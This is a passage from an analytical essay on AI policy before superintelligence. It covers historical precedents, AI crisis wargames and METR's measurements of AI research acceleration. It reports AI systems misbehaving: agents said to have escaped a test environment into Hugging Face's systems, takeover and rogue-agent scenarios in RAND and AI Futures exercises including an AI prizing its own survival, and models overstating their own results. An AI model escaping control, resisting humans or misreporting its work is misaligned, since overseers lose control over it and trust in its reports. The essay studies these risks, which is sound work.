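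The argument from slow diffusion is strongest on jobs and the wider economy, but does much less to rule out a short period of danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. On misuse, they rely instead on defenders keeping up with attackers. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* had accepted their account of the labour market but not of the risks. The original essay also leaves out military AI, including the drone swarms and automated armies that MacAskill and Moorhouse list among their grand challenges. Slow adoption by hospitals and town halls would not slow a company that uses its best models in its own laboratory, or armed forces that want to use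 them.

### Low odds of living at the decisive moment

Many people have believed that they lived at the turning point of history. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops unharvested. A sceptic can reasonably put believers in imminent superintelligence in the same group. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes the related point that printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons all brought upheaval, but societies absorbed each of them into new institutions. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a catastrophe had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to record it.

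William MacAskill gave the argument a more exact form in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, a working paper from 2020. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that we do live at the hinge. MacAskill took this to mean that resources spent directly on doing good now have more expected effect than at any other time, which matters to anyone who could invest the money and let later people spend it. He argued against the claim roughly as follows:

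1. If humanity survives for long, a huge number of people are still to come.
2. Before looking at any evidence, we have no reason to think that we are more influential than all of them.
3. The prior probability that our time is the most influential is therefore tiny.
4. Only extraordinarily strong evidence could overcome it, and the arguments for the hinge are not that strong.

Suppose that humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, and that each century is equally likely to be the hinge. To raise the probability for this century to one half, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times more likely if this century were the hinge than if it were not. MacAskill also argued that later people will probably have more influence than we do, because people's knowledge, and with it their ability to influence events on purpose, has grown over the centuries.

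The argument depends heavily on the prior. In an online discussion of an earlier version, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that the prior should favour early centuries over late ones, because something that settles humanity's whole future can happen only once, and the longer history runs, the more chances it has had to happen already. Under a simple rule of this kind, devised by the mathematician Laplace, an event that has not occurred in *n* centuries has a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) of occurring in the next one. Counting from the origin of our species, some 3,000 centuries ago, gives about 1 in 3,000. Counting from the invention of writing, about 50 centuries ago, gives 1 in 52. With that second prior, the evidence needs to be only about 50 times more likely if this century is the decisive one than if it is not to make the two hypotheses about equally probable. The argument does not establish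 which starting point to use.

Specific evidence can overcome even a very low prior, as when someone checks a lottery ticket and finds that it has won. The current rate of economic growth shows that the modern era is unusual. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has pointed out that an economy growing at 2% a year for 8,200 years would multiply by about 10^70, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy. The current pace therefore can't last long by historical standards. But this doesn't show that the next ten years are more important than the last fifty. Makrehchi suggests tests that bear more directly on AI, such as whether harm grows faster than oversight, and whether a shock overwhelms labour markets and law within months or leaves them years to adapt.

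MacAskill has since become one of the main advocates of early preparation, and the two positions are more compatible than they look. A decade can deserve special policies without being the most influential in history, as long as it contains serious decisions that cannot wait. The prior probability of that is far higher than 1 in 10,000. By this argument, anyone who repeats Parfit's claim needs strong evidence, but a minister who wants a plan for the 2030s needs much less.

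David Thorstad, another philosopher, attacks the "time of perils" hypothesis, which assumes that the risk of extinction will later fall and stay low. His 2023 paper *High Risk, Low Reward* shows that reducing risk now is worth much less without that assumption. In his simplest model, every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only 4*v* when the risk is 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only *v*, the value of one century, however high the risk was, because humanity faces the same risk again in the next.

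The gain becomes enormous only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterward is very low. The table extends the model to a one-tenth cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%.

| What happens to the risk afterwards | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| It stays at 20% for ever | 0.1 |
| It falls to 1% after this century | 2 |
| It falls to 0.01% after this century | 200 |
| It falls to 0.01% after 20 centuries | 3 |

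Thorstad examines several reasons to expect existential risk to fall, including settlements in space and growing human wisdom, and finds none of them strong enough. People who worry about AI usually give a different reason, that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from everything else. Thorstad rejects this too, and has argued separately against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. If the time of perils hypothesis rests on this reason, it depends on the case for superintelligence and so can't also support it.

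His criticism seriously weakens claims that reducing extinction risk today has astronomical value, but the case for government action doesn't depend on them. A two-percentage-point cut in the chance that eight billion people die saves 160 million lives in expectation, even if later centuries count for nothing. The model does imply, though, that if the danger doesn't end when superintelligence arrives, permanent bodies are worth more than a single great effort to get through the next few years.

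### Too early to know, too late to change

Early in the life of a technology, people can change its course easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on the technology and it is hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

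In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Leicht expects some years to pass between the widespread deployment of AGI and superintelligence, and considers this interval decisive. AI will then be a leading political issue, and governments will be ready for drastic measures, "some of them prudent, some of them potentially disastrous". Before then, Leicht argues, proposals that match the scale of the change will not be politically viable, and nobody knows enough to design them well. The specific proposals of recent years were easy to misread and mostly turned out not to apply.

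Leicht worries that AGI will wreck the politics of the period before anyone can use that time well. Mass unemployment among office workers could bring extreme policies, countries without access to the best AI might attack a rival before it became stronger, and lawmakers could lose track of the technology. Leicht would therefore work now on jobs, fair access between countries and governments' understanding of AI, and leave the fight over superintelligence until later.

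This argument depends on the interval being long enough, and Leicht excludes a rapid intelligence explosion from it. Ajeya Cotra's one-year crunch time might begin before most of the public has seen AGI at work. Drastic proposals also became respectable sooner than Leicht expected, well before AI replaced large numbers of office workers. Gabriela Ramos recounts in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that by September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for slower development of frontier models. By then, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

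Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions easy to correct, since he doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. By that standard, detailed rules for systems that nobody has seen are a poor choice. Narayanan and Kapoor give a present-day example of such rules going wrong: a law that classes all of insurance as "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms like software that decides claims. Training officials or requiring companies to report incidents is much easier to undo, and just as useful if the forecast was wrong. Leicht's objection therefore holds against fixing the terms of superintelligence in advance, but it has little force against preparation with a long lead time, which is largely what Leicht's own programme consists of.

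### What an emergency permits

Even if the period is special, saying so may do harm. In the May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people on the basis of expected harm, burdens some who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal process through an emergency declaration or executive order. They don't reject such measures outright, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want.

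Governments have proposed or imposed excessive restrictions before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, in its first draft, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Ordinary institutions corrected the excess in both cases. Congress narrowed the bill to people who knowingly aid a crime, and court rulings and executive action undid the limits on encryption, a technology online banking now depends on. But this correction isn't automatic. The essay also traces part of the FBI's surveillance apparatus to the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite.

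Special government powers over AI would be harder to limit than earlier emergency powers, for two reasons. First, nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, so governments could build one system of control and keep it. AI has no such bottleneck, and freely downloadable models trail the best ones by months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce might start with voluntary tests and end up controlling what researchers may publish. Second, the period before superintelligence has no end date. The case for emergency powers ends when a war or flood does, but a power granted "until superintelligence" might never lapse.

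Emergency measures often concentrate control, which is more dangerous with AI because AI is itself a source of power. If only a few licensed companies may build advanced models, a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it, and outsiders cannot study the systems closely. A rule meant to prevent a takeover by AI could also help the people who run those companies, or the government above them, seize power themselves. But a large number of developers is harder to inspect, and any one of them could release something dangerous, so both arrangements need outside supervision to be safe.

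Industries try to capture their regulators in ordinary times too, but AI companies also supply much of the evidence that AI is dangerous, and they sell protection from it as well as the technology itself. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. This story helps their businesses, because customers and investors don't want to miss something inevitable and governments see little point in trying to stop it. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, notes in *Slippery slop* that Amodei's warnings came with a request for an antitrust exemption so that the companies could slow down together. She compares this to Meta's experiments in self-governance from about 2018, which she thinks served mostly to keep the government away. Ramos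 asks who would choose the supposedly independent evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies.

A warning may be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Stuart Russell, an academic computer scientist, gives a similar warning, and Khan herself wants compulsory tests of advanced systems, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest AI companies. She also notes that laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection already apply to these companies. She objects to who writes the rules, which is no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

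The weakest of these objections is that the framing distracts from present harms. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warns that apocalyptic scenarios could drown out sober debate and block tools that might save lives, such as rapidly designed vaccines. Attention is limited, but in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less worried about its immediate harms. The experiments didn't measure legislators' time, which may be scarcer than the public's concern.

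Slow federal lawmaking also causes much of the neglect. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on transparency rules, audits or legal protection for safety researchers as of May 2026, although they note that both camps support all three. They blame the veto points and procedures that have built up in Washington over decades, which also explain why executive orders look so attractive. A law with an expiry date, enforced by people whom the companies neither choose nor pay, would avoid most of the harms of emergency rule, but Congress might not pass one before the country needed it.

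## What earlier technologies and simulated crises show about preparing in advance

Governments and scientists have tried before to prepare for dangers that most people could not yet see. Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, Covid-19 and the Y2K software fault give some idea of when early action works and who tends to block it, though none closely resembles AI. Officials have also begun to rehearse AI crises in games, which provide more limited evidence.

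### Nuclear weapons

In 1944, more than a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks on controlling it. He expected an arms race after the war if they didn't. Churchill listened with obvious irritation in May. Roosevelt was friendlier in August and promised support, but in September the two leaders met and rejected the idea. Their agreement, preserved in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), kept the project secret and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

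Roosevelt showed this agreement to none of his advisers, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Less than two weeks later, two of them, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, wrote a memo that recommended sharing the science and setting up international inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bush and Conant expected that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about five years after the memo, and the test still surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

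Scientists in Chicago made the next attempt, eight weeks before Hiroshima. Their committee, under the physicist James Franck, wrote in the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers found these arguments unpersuasive.

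After Hiroshima, ideas that had seemed naive became official policy within months. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for a plan, and had it by March 1946. The group believed that inspectors alone could not stop a government from cheating, so it wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed leaving national and private researchers as free as possible in everything else. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a sudden advantage if the scheme collapsed. It would also supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. Such fuel is not technically possible, though experts of the time believed it was.

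Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, changed it so that the Soviet Union would first have to submit to a survey of its resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could walk away before giving up much. Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that kept the veto, required the destruction of all bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. Each side asked the other to surrender its advantage first. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it. The number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

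Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there was more than enough to cause it. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, they had distrusted each other since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, which one large shock might have sent another way, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. (The first warning sits a little awkwardly with "overdetermined".)

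MacAskill and Moorhouse want rivals to agree on sharing before anyone has won the race for superintelligence. Bohr's proposal is probably the nearest precedent, and it failed because the leaders who were ahead preferred secrecy. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted, though his spies had already told him about the project. Like nuclear technology, AI is promising and dangerous, and great powers compete over it. But private companies lead its development, and verifying what they are doing is harder than detecting a nuclear test. By 1946 everyone also knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas AI's dangers have had no comparable demonstration. Finally, more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate. AI has no obvious plateau of this kind, so the incentive to race could last longer.

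### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest kinds of experiment. Researchers complied, although no law required them to and nobody had fallen ill.

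About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match precautions to estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax them within about three years, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than biologists had feared. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the moratorium was a mistake.

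Asilomar is good evidence that a pause can begin without a disaster, but not that the pause prevented one. The moratorium caused little disruption, since it lasted seven months and there were no products to delay. Most of the researchers depended on the same few public funders, who could withdraw their grants. Genentech, the first big company in the field, did not open until April 1976. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg argued that scientists and the public should agree on rules as early as possible, because it is too late once corporate researchers dominate a field. Corporate researchers have already dominated AI for years.

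The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. At the time, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The Asilomar rules therefore restrained people who were willing to be careful but did nothing to stop the Soviet programme. AI researchers met at the same conference centre in January 2017 and endorsed 23 principles, but no funder could enforce them.

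### Covid-19

Experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, but the specific evidence about Covid-19 arrived over a few weeks. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. On 20 January a Chinese government expert confirmed that it spread between people, and three days later the authorities closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. A paper in *The Lancet* on 24 January described 41 hospital patients, of whom about a third had needed intensive care and six had died. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. Italy locked down nationally on 9 March and Britain on 23 March.

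The institutions already existed, and in October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain first and second in the world for preparedness. Some governments had acted by the end of January. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December and recorded seven Covid deaths in all of 2020. South Korean officials met test manufacturers when the country had four known cases, and approved the first test about a week later. South Korea had changed its law after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Recent experience and a ready procedure seem to have mattered more than a high preparedness ranking.

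Waiting to act against Covid-19 was harmful because infections multiplied quickly. If cases double every three and a half days, a week's delay means four times as many cases. Britain's official inquiry reported in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. That figure comes from a model, and some epidemiologists dispute it.

Covid resembles AI in that small numbers look harmless during exponential growth, and the best time to act comes before the public is convinced. But ministers in London could watch hospitals fill in Wuhan and then in Lombardy, and they had well-tested equations for how epidemics spread. No country can watch another go through an intelligence explosion first, and no comparable equations exist for one. AI companies also have shareholders with a stake in the technology's growth, whereas a virus has none, although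 lockdowns do close businesses that have shareholders.

### The Y2K fault

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would read 2000 as 1900. Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, raised the problem in print in 1971. Managers mostly ignored it because they expected to replace the software long before 2000. The problem got wide attention after the consultant Peter de Jager published the article "Doomsday 2000" in 1993. The United States set up a presidential council in 1998, and in 1999 national coordinators began to share information through an international centre with World Bank funding. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion.

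Very little went wrong because of the Y2K bug, although an American spy-satellite system lost data for a few days and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. People still argue about whether the money spent on preparing for the bug prevented a disaster or was largely wasted. The economist John Quiggin thinks much of the spending was unnecessary and that owners of less critical systems could have waited and fixed whatever failed. He and other sceptics point out that countries which did much less had similarly few problems. Engineers who did the work, such as the British software specialist Martyn Thomas, reply that they found and repaired serious faults in testing. The countries that started late also relied less on computers and benefited from corrected software that others had paid for.

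The quiet New Year does not by itself show how serious the original fault was, because it was likely either way once the repairs were in place. The comparison between countries is better evidence, and it suggests that at least some of the spending was excessive. Anyone who prepares successfully for an AI crisis will face the same argument afterwards. They could make it easier to resolve by recording which faults they find and what those faults would have done.

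In most other respects Y2K was a far easier problem. Everyone knew the deadline, and each owner could test its own systems and had a selfish reason to fix them. An AI company has no such deadline, and if it slows down to be careful, it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

### When people cooperate without a disaster

| Case | Who had to act | Could others check? | Commercial stakes | Deadline |
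|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1944–46 | Two rival powers above all | Tests yes, secret work poorly | Small at first | Unknown |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mostly academic laboratories | Funders could check grant holders | Small until 1976 | None |
| Covid-19, early 2020 | Nearly every government | Partly, through tests and case counts | Large, and against early closure | Weeks away, but uncertain |
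| Y2K | Millions of firms and agencies | Owners could test their own systems | Mostly in favour of repair | Exact |
| Frontier AI | A few companies and two leading countries, plus users of downloadable models | Poorly | Very large, mostly in favour of speed | Unknown and disputed |

Cooperation came more easily when the people who had to act gained from acting or lost little by it. The number of actors mattered less than one might expect. Two governments failed to control the atomic bomb, even though millions of organisations managed to deal with Y2K. AI does badly on incentives and on most of the other factors in the table. Its main advantage is that few companies can build the most capable models, so few parties would have to sign an agreement about them.

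Four cases can't establish a rule, though, and people remember these four because they were dramatic. Many problems that officials solved quietly have been forgotten, as have most warnings that came to nothing. In 1976, for example, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped after several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Including more cases like this would make early action look less attractive.

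Some people conclude that only a disaster will make governments coordinate on AI. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present*, cites a Chatham House paper that takes this view and calls even this view too optimistic. He points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. AI companies would still compete with each other after an accident, as would the United States and China, and the accident would not hurt all the competitors equally.

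Cooperation does not always require a disaster, since both Asilomar and the Y2K repairs came before one. A disaster is not enough to ensure cooperation either. Covid killed millions of people, yet governments did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left the rules on sharing viruses and vaccines for later. It is more plausible that rivals who compete for power rarely accept burdensome limits until something has frightened them. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a spectacular technology and a sense of crisis can make radical proposals politically possible, but that the support may be brief. After Hiroshima it lasted less than a year, and Oppenheimer's group spent part of that time working out what to propose. Having a finished plan in August 1945 would probably not have saved international control, because there were many other causes of failure, but it could make the difference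 in a less hopeless case.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Researchers who study AI policy also use tabletop exercises, in which people play leaders responding to an imagined crisis. One of the oldest is Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and was given stricter rules in 2019. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew on 30 game events, and the facilitators oversaw another 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They saw that races between teams repeatedly made the game world less stable. The interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between countries.

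RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs the largest programme. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Each session takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people usually play the senior officials who advise the US president. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and a facilitator leads their discussion of what to recommend. The scenario then moves forward in time, and the crisis usually gets worse.

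*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators attribute it to AI agents that no one controls and that have begun to take over factories. Players in every run got stuck on attribution because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if the AI was acting alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They identified some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

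The players also found they had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, no reliable way to shut down selected machines and no response plan. Much of the expertise they needed was in private companies. Other RAND scenarios revealed similar gaps. In one (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025), China announces a $200 billion push for AGI within a year while an American company says it has already succeeded. In six runs, players wanted a credible way to check the company's claim and a procedure for dealing with it. After a scenario on biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) listed better disease surveillance and early warning among the capabilities to develop.

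European officials had similar trouble. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed in advance when such attacks become a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong project. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards, and the officials lost their leverage over the first company.

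The AI Futures Project runs longer exercises based on its own scenario. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI's capabilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A roll of the dice determined the AI's values, which put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

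### How the design shapes the result

These games are most informative about the people who play them and the institutions they come from. When a serving official discovers that no one has a plan for shutting down infected machines, that gap exists outside the game too, and the official can check it at work the next day. The focus on attribution in Robot Insurgency is less surprising, since the designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn. The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 people in those four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, and one session had a single official among twelve players. That session's discussion is better evidence of how analysts imagine a crisis meeting than of how a cabinet would behave.

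No number of sessions yields the probability of an AI catastrophe. That probability is

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(scenario) × P(catastrophe | scenario),

summed over everything that might happen. The designers choose the scenario, so playing it a hundred times reveals nothing about the first factor. At best the game gives a hint about the second, and only if the players and rules are realistic. RAND's Girven describes the aim as preparedness, "not prediction". *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* was more ambitious, and defined role-play partly as a way to predict a possible future if people follow certain strategies.

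Two sessions of the AI Futures Project's game show how much the starting assumptions can matter. In one, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international pause. The humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and fewer allies to bargain with, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Weak bargaining power is a plausible explanation for the loss, but two sessions with different players can't test it. The project's method is also partly circular. Its researchers list wargames among the sources of *AI 2027* (roughly 25, according to a teaching walkthrough of the scenario), and the scenario then sets the speed of the later games, so a player who comes away convinced that AI could move that fast has learned this from the rules.

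Nobody can play a superintelligence realistically either. Adler admits that a real one would devise better plans than his. A facilitator can compensate by ruling that the AI's schemes succeed, for example by letting it persuade almost anyone, but then the facilitator's beliefs determine the outcome.

Pandemic exercises held before Covid show that even an imperfect simulation can be useful, and that governments can easily ignore its findings. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a severe flu outbreak in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient. In 2019 American officials simulated a flu arriving from China, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, and found confusion about which agency was in charge. Both exercises simulated flu rather than a coronavirus, but most of the weaknesses they revealed reappeared during Covid. By June 2020, when tens of thousands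 of people in Britain had died of Covid, the government had completed eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus.

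## Measurements of how fast AI and its effects are moving

Exercises can show officials what they lack, but measurements of AI progress are more direct evidence of how long they have to get it, and of whether the period before superintelligence has already begun. AI companies hold the most relevant data. If AI is speeding up its own development, their researchers should see the effect long before it reaches the wider economy.

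### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and a forecast for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Zvi, who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

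METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is loose, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on computing power.

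The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's best scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated its earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months ahead of schedule, but Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. Outsiders who saw only the released models could easily have missed the acceleration and taken Mythos for a single jump. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

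METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI but is very uncertain about that figure. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that they still used AI mostly as an assistant and it did little research entirely on its own.

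The staff's own estimates were far higher, with users of the best internal model saying in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) recalls that in its own randomised trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In February 2026 METR reported that 30% to 50% of developers in a later trial were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial was missing the work on which AI helps most and would understate AI's benefit.

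The index has weaknesses too. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently and that the index had at times understated growth in real-world effects.

The public can judge the trend in the index for itself but has to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would halt further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement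 that ETV Bharat published in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, as KSL noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

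### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company makes as much progress in one year as would have taken two at the earlier pace. In that case, automation must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the change, and still greater acceleration must be likely if the trend continues. The company can "observe or expect" this doubling, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

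On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its IPO prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document's judgment applied to a single model, while the prospectus described the direction of the whole company.

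It makes sense to count expectations because by the time benchmark scores establish a faster trend, the research behind them is months old and the next models are in training. Companies can easily be late to notice an acceleration too. Anthropic's first prospectus, on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later Anthropic added that this had already happened. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In May, METR had found that an earlier Anthropic report gave inadequate support for its conclusions about automated research.

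However, an expectation is harder for outsiders to test than a measurement. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them. The declaration is good evidence of what the company believes, but it adds little to METR's data on what has happened. It also has consequences for the company, whose policy calls for closer recording of critical development work and stronger security once the threshold is met.

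### Research that AI still does badly

Several tests from 2026 suggest that AI is not a good researcher on its own, even if it already provides most of a doubling. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though the method was not new to them.

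In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to ordinary academic work. They gave the agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. A second model with different supporting software failed in similar ways. The team had logged its predictions before the runs (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026), which makes it less likely that they fitted their account to the outcome, but two questions are a small sample. In a separate experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents without internet access improved a training procedure, but every ingredient of their best solutions resembled something already in the literature.

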